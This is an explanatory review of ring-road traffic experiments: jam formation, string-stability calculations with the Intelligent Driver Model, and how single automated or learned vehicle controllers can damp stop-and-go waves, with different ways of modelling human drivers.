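# Ring-road experiments with learned vehicle controllers in human traffic

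## What a ring-road experiment tests

Researchers use ring-road experiments to study traffic jams under controlled conditions. They put about twenty vehicles on a circular single-lane track, let people drive them, and wait for stop-and-go waves, which are bands of slow or stopped traffic that travel backwards through the line of cars. They then let an automatic controller set the speed of one vehicle, or sometimes a few, and measure whether the traffic becomes smoother. Some teams use real cars, while others run simulations with formulas in place of the human drivers.

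### The 2008 experiment

The setup comes from Japan. Since the 1990s physicists had worked with mathematical models in which too many cars on the road are enough to cause a jam, while the common view was that jams need a bottleneck, such as an on-ramp or a tunnel. Sugiyama, Fukui and colleagues (2008), in *Traffic jams without bottlenecks*, tested the models' prediction with real drivers. They had tried the idea out in 2000 for a science television programme.

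In the experiment, 22 cars drove around a circle 230 m in circumference, marked out on flat ground. Each car had about 10.5 m of road, including its own length. A traffic model had indicated that smooth flow would be unstable at this density. The drivers first reached about 30 km/h with nearly equal spacing. After that, they only had to follow the car ahead safely and try to maintain their cruising speed. A 360-degree video camera at the centre recorded each car's position.

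Traffic flowed smoothly for a while. Then small differences in the spacing between cars appeared and grew, until several drivers had to stop briefly. A snapshot taken three minutes after the smooth stage shows five cars in a jam. The cars outside it were moving at about 40 km/h, faster than they had started, because stopped cars take up little road and leave more for the rest. The jam moved backwards at roughly 20 km/h, going round the circle in about 41 seconds. A run with 23 cars produced a jam that moved at the same speed.

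Jams on real highways also move backwards at about 20 km/h, which is the main reason to think that a five-car jam on a small circle is the same phenomenon. The time a jam takes to appear varies more. Nakayama, Fukui and colleagues (2009) put it at roughly ten minutes in *Metastability in the formation of an experimental traffic jam*, a more detailed account of a circuit experiment.

To show that crowding causes jams, an experiment has to vary the number of cars and keep everything else the same. *Phase transition in traffic jam experiment on a circuit* (Tadaki, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2013) reports such an experiment, held inside a baseball stadium in Nagoya. The circle was 314 m round, all the cars were the same model, and the number on the track ranged from 10 to 40. Traffic stayed smooth with 25 cars or fewer and jammed with 28 or more, and the stopped cluster again moved backwards at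 about 20 km/h. On the first of the two days, however, the drivers were extremely cautious, and their speeds did not become more uneven as cars were added. The team left most of that day's sessions out of the main analysis. Jamming therefore depends heavily on both density and how people happen to be driving.

### How a small slowdown becomes a jam

When a driver in dense traffic slows slightly, the driver behind reacts a moment later, and the gap between them shrinks in the meantime. Matching the first car's new speed would leave the gap too short, so the second driver has to go slower than the first did, at least briefly, to widen it again. The third driver then faces a bigger slowdown, also reacts late, and brakes harder still.

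If, for example, each driver enlarged a dip in speed by a fifth, a dip of 1 km/h would grow to about 32 km/h after 19 more drivers, enough to stop a car cruising at 30 km/h. Engineers call this growth from car to car string instability. In light traffic, the gaps are long enough for drivers to absorb a small dip without braking much, so it dies out.

Once some cars have stopped, the jam persists because another car arrives at the back as the one at the front pulls away. The jam therefore moves backwards, even though no car does. On a ring, it also returns to the driver who started it.

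Variations in speed can also grow along a line of cars on a road that isn't circular. Jiang, Hu and colleagues (2014), in *Traffic Experiment Reveals the Nature of Car-Following*, sent a line of 25 cars down a 3.2 km stretch of ordinary road in Hefei, China. The leading driver held a steady speed, and the others drove as they normally would, without overtaking. The variation in speed increased from car to car towards the back of the line. When the leader drove at about 15 km/h, some cars near the back occasionally stopped completely.

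### Why researchers use a circle

Traffic density is hard to hold constant on a public road. Cars join and leave, change lanes and bunch up at junctions, and any of these can start a wave or break one up. On a ring, the same 22 cars stay on the road for the whole run, so the density doesn't change. The ring has one lane and no ramps, and the line of traffic has no front or back end, so any wave that appears comes from how the drivers respond to one another.

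A ring also keeps stop-and-go waves from running off the back of the line of cars, as they would on a straight test road. *The Lord of the Ring Road* (2022), a review of control methods for this setting, says that these waves do not dissipate by themselves on a ring. A wave that vanishes soon after a controller takes over therefore probably vanished because of the controller. This is not certain, because Tadaki and colleagues saw slow-moving clusters come and go without a controller in a session with 34 cars.

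Bahavarnia and Taha (2024), in *How many autonomous vehicles are required to stabilize traffic flow?*, point out that theorists who model a ring road need no assumptions about what happens at the ends of the road, and can calibrate their models with existing experiments. A ring also corresponds mathematically to an endless straight road on which the same sequence of vehicles repeats. A ring with one controlled vehicle and 21 human drivers is therefore equivalent to an endless road on which every 22nd vehicle is under automatic control, a penetration rate of 4.5%. Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017), in *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, relied on this correspondence when they ran a ring-road trial in Arizona with one controlled car to mimic a highway where few vehicles are automated.

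A ring only partly reproduces a straight road. A car that slows down on a ring eventually slows everyone, including the cars in front of it, whereas on a straight road, as *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) notes, it would just fall behind. Researchers still use the ring despite this difference. *Mixed Traffic Control and Coordination from Pixels* (2023), a paper on training controllers with images of the road, describes the 22-vehicle version as a widely used benchmark, and Bahavarnia and Taha (2026) do their calculations on a single-lane circle in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow Via Autonomous Vehicles*.

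### Mixed autonomy and learned controllers

Traffic in which automation controls some vehicles and people drive the rest is called mixed autonomy. Wu, Kreidieh and colleagues (2017), in *Flow*, use the term for any share of automated vehicles between none and all. A ring with one automated car is near the low end of that range. Di and Shi (2020), in *A Survey on Autonomous Vehicle Control in the Era of Mixed-Autonomy*, consider mixed autonomy the hardest stage to model, because the different kinds of vehicle interact in complex ways that are not yet well understood.

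The automated car is the controlled vehicle, which papers also call an AV (autonomous vehicle), a CAV (connected and automated vehicle) or a robot vehicle. On a single-lane ring, the controller sets only the car's speed or acceleration. In the Arizona trial, a person held the steering wheel throughout.

Controllers are either hand-designed or learned. Engineers write the rule for a hand-designed controller themselves, using a model of traffic or a sensible driving habit. Several of these controllers are based on the idea "hold the average speed of the traffic unless the gap gets too short." For a learned controller, engineers choose a flexible formula, usually a small neural network, and a training procedure finds the numbers that go into it.

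The main example in Wu and colleagues' work is simple enough to describe in full. They simulated 22 vehicles on a ring. The Intelligent Driver Model, a standard formula for how a driver speeds up and slows down, governed 21 of them, with some random noise added. The remaining vehicle had a learned controller. The simulation advanced in steps of a tenth of a second, and the controller worked from three numbers:

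- the controlled vehicle's own speed
- the gap to the vehicle ahead
- the relative speed of the two vehicles

The controller takes these three numbers as its observation and outputs an acceleration. It has no information about the other 20 vehicles, so it cannot directly detect where the wave is on the ring. The simplest network that Wu and colleagues trained had two layers of three units each, with about thirty adjustable numbers in total.

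Reinforcement learning sets those numbers by trial and error. The program runs the simulation with the current numbers, scores the outcome, changes the numbers in a direction that should improve the score, and repeats. The score is called the reward, and here it combined the average speed of all 22 vehicles with a penalty on acceleration.

The reward covers the whole ring, while the observation covers only one gap. The controlled vehicle cannot overtake, so hurrying adds little to the reward. Removing the wave raises the average speed, so training favours whatever way of driving does that, even though the controller is given no definition of a wave. One drawback is that the reward has no separate term for the gap, so the distance the controlled vehicle keeps affects the score only through speed and acceleration.

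The original papers use several names for the same things, and Di and Shi list some of them. AI researchers call a control law a policy, and they maximise a reward where control engineers minimise a cost.

### The question and the evidence

Each of these experiments tests whether traffic improves for the human drivers once a controller takes over one of the cars, by how much, and at what risk. Researchers usually let a wave form first and use the traffic before the controller takes over as the baseline. In Arizona, traffic was unsteady for at least 45 seconds before the controller came on. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the controlled vehicle drove like the simulated humans for the first 75 seconds of each run.

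The measurements have to cover the whole ring, since a controlled car that drives smoothly while everyone behind it stops and starts has achieved little. They also need lower and upper reference points. Wu and colleagues use the all-human ring with stop-and-go waves as the lower one, reasoning that anyone with a worse controller could replace it with a human driver. The upper one is uniform flow, in which all vehicles keep the same spacing and the same constant speed. They treat both as close approximations because they calculate them for a ring with no controlled vehicle.

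Smoothness alone is a poor goal, because a controlled car could make traffic very even by crawling round at walking pace, which would delay everyone. A much milder version of this occurred in one of the three Arizona tests, where speeds became far more even but throughput, the number of vehicles passing a point per hour, fell by 2.5%. Risk needs separate attention too, because a controller might smooth traffic by driving too close to the car ahead or braking sharply. Researchers have to infer danger from the way the vehicles move rather than from crashes, which the organisers do everything they can to prevent. The Arizona drivers, for example, were told to steer out of the circle if anything looked unsafe.

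Trials with human drivers have established that traffic waves form on a ring and, in Arizona, that one controlled car can damp them, but the Arizona controllers were all designed by hand. The ring-road evidence found so far for learned controllers comes entirely from simulation. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* (2025) mentions road tests of machine-learning control in real traffic by a research group called the CIRCLES Consortium, but these were not on a ring.

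A practical reason for the split is the amount of driving that training requires. Wu and colleagues collected six million samples to train their controllers. If each sample is a step of a tenth of a second, that is almost seven days of continuous circling, whereas the Arizona runs lasted seven to ten minutes each to keep the drivers from getting tired. A simulator can easily produce seven days of driving at any density the experimenter chooses, but its drivers are copies of a formula, and a controller trained among them has adapted to that formula. Jiang and colleagues compared four standard driver models, including the Intelligent Driver Model, with their 25 real cars. In all four models, speed variations built up along the line of cars in a different pattern from the one on the road.

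## Choosing track length and vehicle number so that traffic is unstable

Tadaki and colleagues put 25 cars on a 314 m circle, and the human drivers kept traffic smooth unaided. If a team repeated this setup with a controller driving one car, ten minutes of smooth traffic would not show that the controller had helped, because a controller that copied a human driver would have produced the same result.

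A useful test needs a track length and number of cars at which uncontrolled traffic forms waves. In a simulation, the experimenter can calculate which combinations do this before running anything. With real drivers, earlier experiments give a rough threshold, which the experimenter has to confirm with an uncontrolled run using the same drivers. Checking for instability also matters when training a learned controller, because a stable simulated ring has no waves to remove, so a controller that damps waves earns nearly the same reward as one that doesn't.

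### The Intelligent Driver Model

Most of the simulated drivers in this field follow the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which gives a driver's acceleration at each moment:

acceleration = a × [1 − (v/v₀)^δ − (S/s)²]

S = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

The symbols, with the values for the example below, are:

- v: the driver's own speed
- Δv: the closing speed, which is the driver's own speed minus the leader's
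- s: the gap to the car ahead
- S: the gap the driver wants at that moment
- v₀: the speed the driver would choose on an empty road (30 m/s)
- δ: an exponent that sets how sharply acceleration fades near v₀ (4)
- a: the maximum acceleration (1 m/s²)
- b: a comfortable rate of braking (1.5 m/s²)
- T: the time gap the driver likes to keep (1 s)
- s₀: the gap in stationary traffic (2 m)

On an empty road only the first two terms in the bracket matter, and the driver accelerates until reaching v₀. In traffic the third term dominates, and it reduces acceleration more as the actual gap shrinks relative to the wanted gap. The wanted gap lengthens when the driver is closing in on the car ahead.

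### The speed of uniform flow

Take 22 cars, each 5 m long, on a 260 m ring. Each car has 260/22 = 11.82 m of road, which leaves a gap of 6.82 m. In uniform flow nobody accelerates and nobody closes in on anybody, so both the acceleration and Δv are zero, and the formula reduces to

s = (s₀ + vT) / √(1 − (v/v₀)⁴)

A gap of 6.82 m gives v = 4.82 m/s, or about 17 km/h. This is far below 30 m/s, so the square root is almost 1 and (s − s₀)/T is a quick estimate of the speed. Multiplying speed by density gives a throughput of about 1,470 vehicles an hour. These drivers are more timid than the people on the 230 m track in 2008, who started at about 30 km/h with less road per car.

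A speed of 4.82 m/s is the natural target for a controller on this ring. Traffic could move at that speed, but whether it stays there depends on what happens after a vehicle deviates slightly.

### When a small disturbance grows

Near uniform flow, a driver's response to small deviations is close to a straight-line rule:

acceleration ≈ α1 × (extra gap) − α2 × (own extra speed) + α3 × (leader's extra speed)

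"Extra" means the difference from the uniform-flow value. Differentiating the IDM at uniform flow gives the three coefficients:

- α1 = 2aS²/s³ = 0.293
- α3 = (2aS/s²) × v/(2√(ab)) = 0.577
- α2 = α3 + 2aST/s² + 4av³/v₀⁴ = 0.870

An extra metre of gap makes the driver accelerate at 0.29 m/s², and driving 1 m/s too fast makes the driver slow down at 0.87 m/s².

Now let the leader's speed ripple gently up and down at a frequency of ω radians per second. The follower's speed ripples at the same frequency, but with a different size. Cui, Seibold and colleagues (2017), in *Stabilizing Traffic Flow via a Single Autonomous Vehicle*, use the ratio of the two, which engineers call the transfer function, to decide whether traffic is stable. The square of the ratio's size is

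(α1² + α3²ω²) / [(α1 − ω²)² + α2²ω²]

If the bottom is larger than the top, the ripple shrinks on its way to the follower. Multiplying out, the bottom exceeds the top by ω² × (ω² + α2² − α3² − 2α1). For very slow ripples, which are the long waves, ω² is negligible inside the bracket, so they die out only if

α2² − α3² − 2α1 ≥ 0

When this holds, faster ripples shrink as well, and the line of cars is string stable. In the example, the sum is 0.757 − 0.332 − 0.586 = −0.16, so the condition fails. Each driver amplifies ripples with periods longer than about 16 seconds and shrinks faster ones.

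Whether traffic is unstable depends on the drivers as well as the density. Raising only the maximum acceleration a from 1 to 2 m/s² leaves the uniform-flow speed at 4.82 m/s but changes the stability criterion from −0.16 to +0.13, so the same 22 cars on the same 260 m track would drive smoothly indefinitely. If a simulation study reports the number of cars and the track length but not the driver parameters, readers can't tell whether the traffic would have been unstable without the learned controller.

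### Small rings are calmer than the formula suggests

A ripple that passes through every car on a ring returns to where it began and must line up with itself, so only waves that fit around the ring a whole number of times are possible. Cui and colleagues express this condition by requiring the transfer function, raised to the power of the number of cars, to equal 1. The solutions of that equation give the growth rate of each possible wave.

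In the 22-car example, only the longest wave grows. It has one crowded patch on the ring and doubles in size about every 34 seconds. The next longest wave, with two crowded patches, slowly fades. A ripple of 1 cm/s would need about nine doublings, or five minutes, to become as large as the uniform-flow speed. An uncontrolled two-minute run could therefore look smooth even on a ring that is certain to jam. Nakayama and colleagues reported about ten minutes for their circuit, which suggests that real traffic can take even longer to jam.

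The longest wave also decides how many cars the ring needs. Repeating the calculation for other numbers of the same drivers on 260 m gives the following:

| Cars | Gap (m) | Uniform-flow speed (m/s) | α2² − α3² − 2α1 | Longest wave |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 11.25 | 9.20 | −0.08 | halves in about 3 minutes |
| 17 | 10.29 | 8.26 | −0.09 | doubles in about 3 minutes |
| 20 | 8.00 | 5.99 | −0.13 | doubles in 42 seconds |
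| 22 | 6.82 | 4.82 | −0.16 | doubles in 34 seconds |

With 16 cars the formula gives a negative number, yet the traffic settles down because the waves that would grow are too long to fit on the track. Shrinking the experiment has the same effect, so traffic is stable with 11 cars on a 130 m track even though their spacing is the same as in the original example.

A result of zero or more therefore guarantees smooth traffic on a ring of any size, but a negative result guarantees waves only as the number of cars grows without limit. *Virtual Rings on Highways* states that an infinitely long ring of identical drivers is stable exactly when an open chain of them is string stable. For a ring of about 20 cars, it is worth solving the full equation and choosing a setting well inside the unstable range. Traffic with 17 cars would be unstable, but a wave would take three minutes to double and would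 hardly appear in a normal run.

All of this, including the straight-line rule, applies only to small disturbances. A driver who brakes hard may still start a jam on a ring where small ones die out.

### The threshold with real drivers

The Nagoya experiment by Tadaki and colleagues is the best available guide for a test with people. Fifty-two college students took turns driving. The team asked them to aim for 30 km/h and otherwise drive normally, without taking risks. A laser scanner at the centre of the circle located each car about five times a second, so the team could compare the spread of speeds between sessions. Traffic stayed smooth with 25 cars and jammed with 28, so the team estimated that the critical density was between 0.08 and 0.09 cars per metre.

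That threshold isn't sharp. In the sessions with 28 to 30 cars, some measurements looked like free traffic and others, at the same density, looked like jammed traffic. The team took this as a sign of metastability, meaning that smooth flow can last until something disturbs it.

Twenty-two cars on a 260 m track give a density of 0.085 cars per metre, which is within the uncertain range. The simulated drivers in the example will produce a wave at that density, but real drivers might not. Sugiyama and colleagues used 22 cars on 230 m, a density of 0.096, which is safely above the range. An experimenter starting with 22 cars on 260 m could also get above it by adding two cars or by shortening the track to about 240 m.

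The density at which jams begin also depends on speed. On Japanese expressways, where free traffic averages about 120 km/h, jams begin at around 0.025 cars per metre. Free traffic in the stadium moved at about 40 km/h. Tadaki and colleagues argue that the two thresholds are consistent, because drivers who go three times as fast need three times the headway. Drivers told to aim for 20 km/h on a test track would presumably jam only at a higher density.

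But adding cars doesn't always make a wave more likely. In the one session with 40 cars, speeds hardly varied. Some traffic models predict that very dense traffic becomes stable again, but the drivers were unusually cautious that day, so the team could not tell whether it had seen this effect. Either way, a controller tested in such traffic would have had no wave to reduce.

### What one controlled car has to do

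Once the uncontrolled ring is unstable, the same coefficients determine how strongly the controlled car must damp ripples in the traffic. How fast a ripple grows depends on its frequency, and Bahavarnia and Taha (2026) give a formula for the worst case. In the 22-car example, the fastest-growing ripple repeats about every 24 seconds, and each human driver enlarges it by about 3%.

If a controlled car replaces one of the 22 drivers, a ripple that starts behind it passes through 21 human drivers before reaching it again from the front. If each driver amplifies the ripple by a factor of 1.03, it grows by a factor of 1.03^21, or about 1.9. The disturbance is then no bigger after a full lap if the controlled car passes on at most 1/1.9 of the ripple, or about 53%.

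The 53% limit applies at the worst frequency. The controlled car must also meet limits at the other frequencies, but these are looser, at about 59% for a ripple that repeats every 31 seconds and 82% for one that repeats every minute. It does not need to reduce ripples that repeat more often than every 16 seconds, because the human drivers already do. For the slowest ripples, the limit approaches 100%. The car could not meet a much lower limit there, because a car that cannot overtake must eventually follow any lasting change in the speed of the traffic.

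Cui and colleagues propose a simple way to meet such limits. The controlled car drives like the others but also corrects its speed towards the uniform-flow speed, in proportion to the difference between the two. With the numbers above, a correction of 1.5 m/s² for each 1 m/s of difference meets the limits at every frequency. A correction of 1.32 would just satisfy the 53% limit but would pass on too much of the 31-second ripple. The method requires the car to know the uniform-flow speed, which it would have to estimate in real traffic.

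Meeting the limit at every frequency is sufficient for stability but not necessary. A wave grows on a ring only if the disturbance returns from its lap both larger and in step with itself. Meeting the limit rules out amplification at every frequency, including those at which the returning disturbance would be out of step and could not build up. With 11 cars on 130 m, for example, every driver amplifies slow ripples, yet the traffic is stable. On a very long ring, some wave that fits always lies close to the worst frequency, so meeting the limit becomes necessary too.

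For the 22-car ring with Cui and colleagues' method, the exact calculation lowers the necessary correction only from about 1.48 to 1.46. It matters far more in Bahavarnia and Taha's simulation of 12 human drivers whose coefficients differed at random by up to 5%. Three controlled vehicles were needed to pass the sufficient test, but only one to pass the exact test.

With one controlled vehicle instead of three, cars strayed 28% further from their proper positions, and the model's margin of safety fell by 92%. Bahavarnia and Taha measure this margin as the smallest change in the model's coefficients that would make the traffic unstable again. Nobody knows the coefficients of real drivers precisely, so a design that barely passes the exact test could easily fail on a track. The stricter test requires more controlled vehicles than the model needs, but some of that excess protects against errors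 in the coefficients.

### What a single vehicle can and cannot change

The calculation so far tests whether one particular controller is good enough, not whether any controller could succeed. *Smoothing Traffic Flow via Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Wang and Li, 2018) answers this more general question for a ring of identical drivers with one controlled vehicle that can observe all the others. The controlled vehicle cannot change the sum of all the spacings, which always equals the length of the ring, but everything else either responds to it or dies out on its own. A single vehicle can therefore always stabilise the flow, whatever the number of cars and however their identical drivers respond, as long as they respond in sensible directions, such as slowing when the gap shrinks.

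Because the gaps add up to a fixed length, any road the controlled car gives up goes to the other drivers, who then drive faster, and any extra road it takes slows them down. In the 22-car example, if the controlled car follows at 2 m instead of 6.82 m, the other 21 drivers each gain about 23 cm, and the steady speed rises from 4.82 to 5.05 m/s. If the controlled car keeps a comfortable gap of 20 m, the steady speed drops to 4.19 m/s, a loss of 13%.

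Zheng and colleagues count the gain as an advantage of automation, and in their simulations traffic became over 6% faster with 5% of vehicles automated. They put the upper limit of the gain at the point where the controlled vehicle's spacing falls to zero. A result above the uniform-flow speed is therefore a reason to check the gap, because the controller may have gained the extra speed by tailgating. Cui and colleagues avoid the issue by assuming that the controlled car keeps the same spacing as a human driver. They reason that on a highway other cars would cut into a longer gap, and people nearby would see a shorter one as unsafe.

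*Impact of Disturbances on Mixed Traffic Control with Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) examines a weakness in this account. The part of the system that the controller cannot influence is only marginally stable, which means that a disturbance there neither grows nor fades by itself. Such a disturbance can cause problems that the controller cannot remove.

The proof for identical drivers relies on a symmetry that disappears when drivers differ, as real drivers do. In *Controllability Analysis and Optimal Control of Mixed Traffic Flow*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2020) proved by a different method that one controlled vehicle can still stabilise the ring under what they call a very mild condition. Each human driver in their model may follow a different rule, either of the IDM type or of a related type called the optimal velocity model, in which drivers adjust towards a speed that depends on their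 gap. "Uniform flow" here means only that all the cars share one speed, since each driver keeps a different gap at that speed.

Wang and colleagues also limited the information available to the controlled vehicle, since in practice it would receive data from only some of the cars around it. Their proof shows that some controller could stabilise traffic in principle, but it does not guarantee that a controller with few observations, whether hand-written or learned, will do so.

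### How many drivers one vehicle can manage

Taken literally, these proofs imply that one automated car could stabilize a ring of ten thousand cars. Cui and colleagues reached the same conclusion for identical drivers and noted that it contradicts common sense. Part of the explanation is that the strength of the automated car's correction must grow exponentially with the number of cars. They considered this too weak an objection by itself, because a strong correction to a tiny error is still a small force.

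The main difficulty is that a disturbance can grow before it reaches the controlled car. In one simulation with 44 vehicles, the disturbance started at the car directly behind the controlled one, so it travelled backwards through all the human drivers and grew along the way. A stronger controller removed more of the disturbance when it arrived, but the peak just before arrival was the same in every run. Calling traffic "stable" means only that a disturbance will eventually fade, and it may become very large first.

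If a ripple grows 3% per car, as in the worked example, it grows by a factor of about 1.8 before it reaches the controlled car on a 22-car ring, and about 19 on a 100-car ring. Real drivers also constantly create new disturbances. When Cui and colleagues added random noise to every vehicle, the typical deviation in speed rose exponentially with distance from the controlled car. They estimated that one vehicle can probably stabilise between 20 and 40 cars under realistic conditions. The usual ring has about 22 cars, near the low end of that range, so success there is weak evidence that control would work with a much smaller share of automated cars.

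Bahavarnia and Taha's 2024 letter again assumes identical drivers and no noise, but restricts each of the controller's three coefficients to a fixed range because real controllers cannot have unlimited strength. This restriction limits how many human-driven cars one controlled vehicle can stabilise. In the main example, where the coefficients lie between 0.01 and 2, the limit is 184 cars, and 400 cars require three controlled vehicles.

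The much higher figure of 184 measures something different from the 20 to 40. Each driver in that example enlarges the worst ripple by about 2.4%, so it would grow about 80-fold before reaching the controlled vehicle. A wobble of 0.1 m/s would become 8 m/s, which is too large for the assumption of small disturbances to hold. The best controller in the example also reacts strongly to errors in its own speed but hardly at all to the gap or the car ahead, so the traffic takes minutes to settle. Bahavarnia and Taha note a huge gap between their idealised results and practice.

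Their 2026 paper shows how much the required number of controlled vehicles depends on the permitted range of the controller's coefficients. One example uses the same human drivers as the 2024 letter, all identical to one another, but requires every coefficient to be at least 0.8, which forces the controlled vehicle to respond to the gap and to the car ahead. For 24 human drivers, the sufficient test then requires five controlled vehicles and the exact test requires four. Four is one for every six drivers, compared with one for every 184 in the letter.

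Differences between drivers raise the required number of controlled vehicles a little further. When Bahavarnia and Taha randomly varied the 24 drivers' coefficients by up to 15%, the exact test required five controlled vehicles instead of four. They leave noise for future work, so Cui and colleagues' range of 20 to 40 remains the more relevant guide for planning a ring with human drivers.

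## Representing human drivers

How many cars one controlled vehicle can manage depends on how strongly people amplify a ripple and how much noise they add, and nobody has exact figures for either. Every team that sets up a ring has to decide what will stand in for ordinary drivers. The options, from cheapest to most expensive, are:

- simulated drivers who all follow one formula, with random noise added
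- formulas fitted to recorded traffic
- simulated drivers who sometimes copy accelerations measured on a real road
- people in driving simulators
- people in cars

Further down the list, the experimenter has less control and is less able to repeat a run exactly, but nobody has to specify the drivers' behaviour in advance. Training a learned controller takes days of driving, so it has to happen near the top. A team can test the finished controller anywhere on the list.

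### One formula with added noise

Simulations of the ring usually model every human driver with the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), using the same parameters for each, and add a small random number to each acceleration. This noise starts the wave. Without it, identical drivers with equal speeds and gaps would keep them forever, even at an unstable density, because there would be no disturbance to grow.

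With these simulated drivers, the experimenter knows why the wave forms and can calculate how fast it will grow. A controller that fails with them will probably fail with people too, but success shows only that it can handle 21 identical, rather calm drivers.

*EnduRL* (Poudel, Li and Heaslip, 2023) compared simulated accelerations with those of real cars on Interstate 24 in Tennessee. The simulation used the IDM with noise and the same driver parameters as in the 22-car example above. The simulated cars accelerated and braked more gently, with 92% of accelerations within ±0.5 m/s². On the highway, 68% were within that range, and the rest reached as far as ±3 m/s².

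The IDM formula itself causes part of this difference. Its bracketed term can never exceed 1, so a driver with a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² cannot accelerate harder than that except through the added noise. Changing the traffic density therefore would not reproduce the upper end of the real distribution.

The comparison is not exact, though. A follow-up paper, *CARL* (Poudel, Li and Li, 2024), gives the rules for selecting the highway data. The recording covered 6.75 km of road for four hours and yielded 172,000 acceleration values. A car counted only if it had followed another car in the same lane for at least five seconds, was less than 124 m behind it, and was moving at more than a tenth of the speed limit. That last rule removes traffic slower than about 11 km/h, a speed that cars in a ring-road jam constantly pass through. Small errors in recorded positions also produce larger errors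 in acceleration. Either the speed rule or these errors could explain some of the 24-point difference. However, the published histogram covers densities of 70 to 150 vehicles per kilometre, which includes the usual ring's density of about 85.

Increasing the noise would not make the simulated drivers much more realistic, because a person's mistakes last longer than a simulation step. Suppose the noise typically alters a car's acceleration by 0.2 m/s² and changes at random every tenth of a second. These alterations mostly cancel, so after one second they have typically changed the car's speed by only 0.06 m/s. A driver who made the same error in acceleration for the whole second would change speed by 0.2 m/s, and one who looked away for three seconds and then braked would change speed by far more.

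### Models fitted to recorded traffic

A modeller can also adjust a formula until the traffic it simulates resembles a recording of real traffic. Ring experiments suit this well because a single camera at the centre can film every car for the whole run.

*Dampening traffic waves with autonomous vehicles*, by Stern, Wu and colleagues, describes a series of ring runs held in Urbana, Illinois, in July 2016 with 12 to 22 vehicles. A 360-degree camera recorded the cars' positions, and a scanner plugged into each car's diagnostic port logged its speed, engine speed and fuel use. The team varied the number of cars partly to learn which densities and speeds produce waves.

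They then fitted a version of the optimal velocity model in which drivers also tend to match the speed of the car ahead. They chose the parameters so that the simulated ring agreed with the real one on the average speed, the time a wave took to grow, and the wave's speed. With those parameters, the model was unstable at the densities of the experiment, as the real traffic was. They used the fitted model to design a controller, which stabilised a simulated ring of 22 vehicles.

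Fitting to overall quantities reproduces the wave, which matters most for testing a wave-damping controller. But three averages give little information about individual drivers. A ring of identical drivers and a ring with a few erratic ones might match all three equally well, and the second could be much harder to control. Testing the controller on the model used to design it is also too easy a test, since any error in the model affects the design and the result in the same way.

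Recordings of individual cars let modellers fit driver models more closely. In 2019, Fangyu Wu and colleagues published data from eight ring runs in *Tracking vehicle trajectories and fuel rates in phantom traffic jams*. A modeller can use each car's trajectory to fit a separate set of parameters to each driver, or fit the model to some runs and check it against the others.

Even with well-chosen parameters, a formula cannot produce behaviour that it has no term for. According to the CARL paper, fitted versions of the IDM also often do poorly on traffic other than the data used to fit them. *Taming Spontaneous Stop-and-Go Traffic Waves* uses a different kind of formula, in which each simulated driver chooses how to drive by maximising a personal utility. Its simulations follow the set-up of the Nagoya experiment and include noise and differences between drivers.

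### Sampled accelerations

A simulation can use recorded driving directly instead of fitting a formula to it. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) does this for a highway, with a fast one-lane simulator built around real trajectories. The simulator leaves out lane changes, so the team added a lane-changing model they had calibrated on data.

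A car that replays a recording cannot react to other vehicles. This is acceptable for traffic ahead of the controlled vehicle on a straight road, but on a ring, every car ahead is also behind. If all the human-driven cars replayed recordings, the controller would have no effect on them to measure.

Poudel and colleagues solved this in EnduRL by interrupting the formula instead of replacing it. Their simulated drivers follow the IDM most of the time, but now and then one of them accelerates or brakes by an amount drawn from the range seen on Interstate 24. The program chooses these disturbances in four steps:

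1. It picks how many disturbances each driver will cause in six minutes, with every number from 10 to 30 equally likely. That was the range in the data.
2. It picks the strength of each disturbance, with every value from −3 to +3 m/s² equally likely.
3. It picks how long the disturbance lasts, between the shortest and longest durations in the data. The distribution is a triangle, with its peak at a duration matched to the chosen strength.
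4. It assigns the disturbance to a human-driven vehicle at random.

With 21 human drivers, a new disturbance begins somewhere on the ring every 0.6 to 1.7 seconds on average.

The second step makes the disturbances much harsher than a random sample of real driving. Because every strength from −3 to +3 m/s² is equally likely, only one in six disturbances falls within ±0.5 m/s², compared with 68% of the highway measurements. A third of the disturbances are stronger than 2 m/s². The range and durations come from real traffic, but the mix of mild and severe events does not, so EnduRL's drivers are best seen as a stress test. Earlier controllers did worse under it, sometimes worse than having no controlled vehicle at all. This is good evidence that they are fragile, but it does not show how much performance they would lose on a real road.

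The disturbances also don't depend on the situation, so a simulated driver may accelerate hard with a car just ahead, which a real driver would rarely do. To address this, CARL uses a small neural network with 801 parameters to set the acceleration when a driver is close to the car ahead. Poudel and colleagues trained the network on the highway data to predict a real driver's acceleration from the driver's speed, the distance to the car ahead and that car's speed. At longer distances, CARL samples accelerations at random as before.

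The network probably still makes close following more regular than it really is. It was trained to minimise the average squared error, which favours predicting the average of what different drivers did in the same situation. If half of them braked hard and half did nothing, the network would brake gently, which none of them did.

### People in driving simulators

A driving simulator puts a real person in control of one simulated car. In *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams*, Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov (2022) did this with 24 people and a virtual copy of the Arizona ring. Each participant sat in a fixed car seat with a wheel, pedals and a 55-inch screen, and drove one of 21 cars. A model related to the IDM controlled the other 20, which started bunched up behind the participant, so there was a jam from the beginning.

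Each person drove for eight minutes under each of three conditions. In the first, they worked the pedals themselves. In the second, the accelerator became stiffer or softer to nudge the driver towards the speed that one of the Arizona controllers would have set. In the third, that controller worked both pedals, and the participant only steered and watched the road.

When people drove unaided, 9 of the 24 failed to clear the jam by the end. With the nudging pedal, 2 failed, and with full automation the jam always cleared. The team counted a jam as cleared once no car was standing still, so traffic could still be somewhat uneven.

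The more surprising result is that 15 people cleared a jam without help. Ordinary driving may damp waves more often than the formulas suggest. But we can't rule out that the jam faded by itself, because the experiment had no run in which the driver model controlled all 21 cars. Such a run would have taken very little effort and would have shown which explanation was right.

The simulator also let the team study inattention, which a formula like the IDM leaves out. At the end of the nudging and automated sessions, they fed the controller a false gap of 1,000 m, as though its camera had stopped detecting the car ahead. Under full automation, the car then accelerated towards its leader, and 5 of the 24 participants failed to brake in time and hit it. Nobody crashed with the nudging pedal, although with so few people the difference was not statistically significant.

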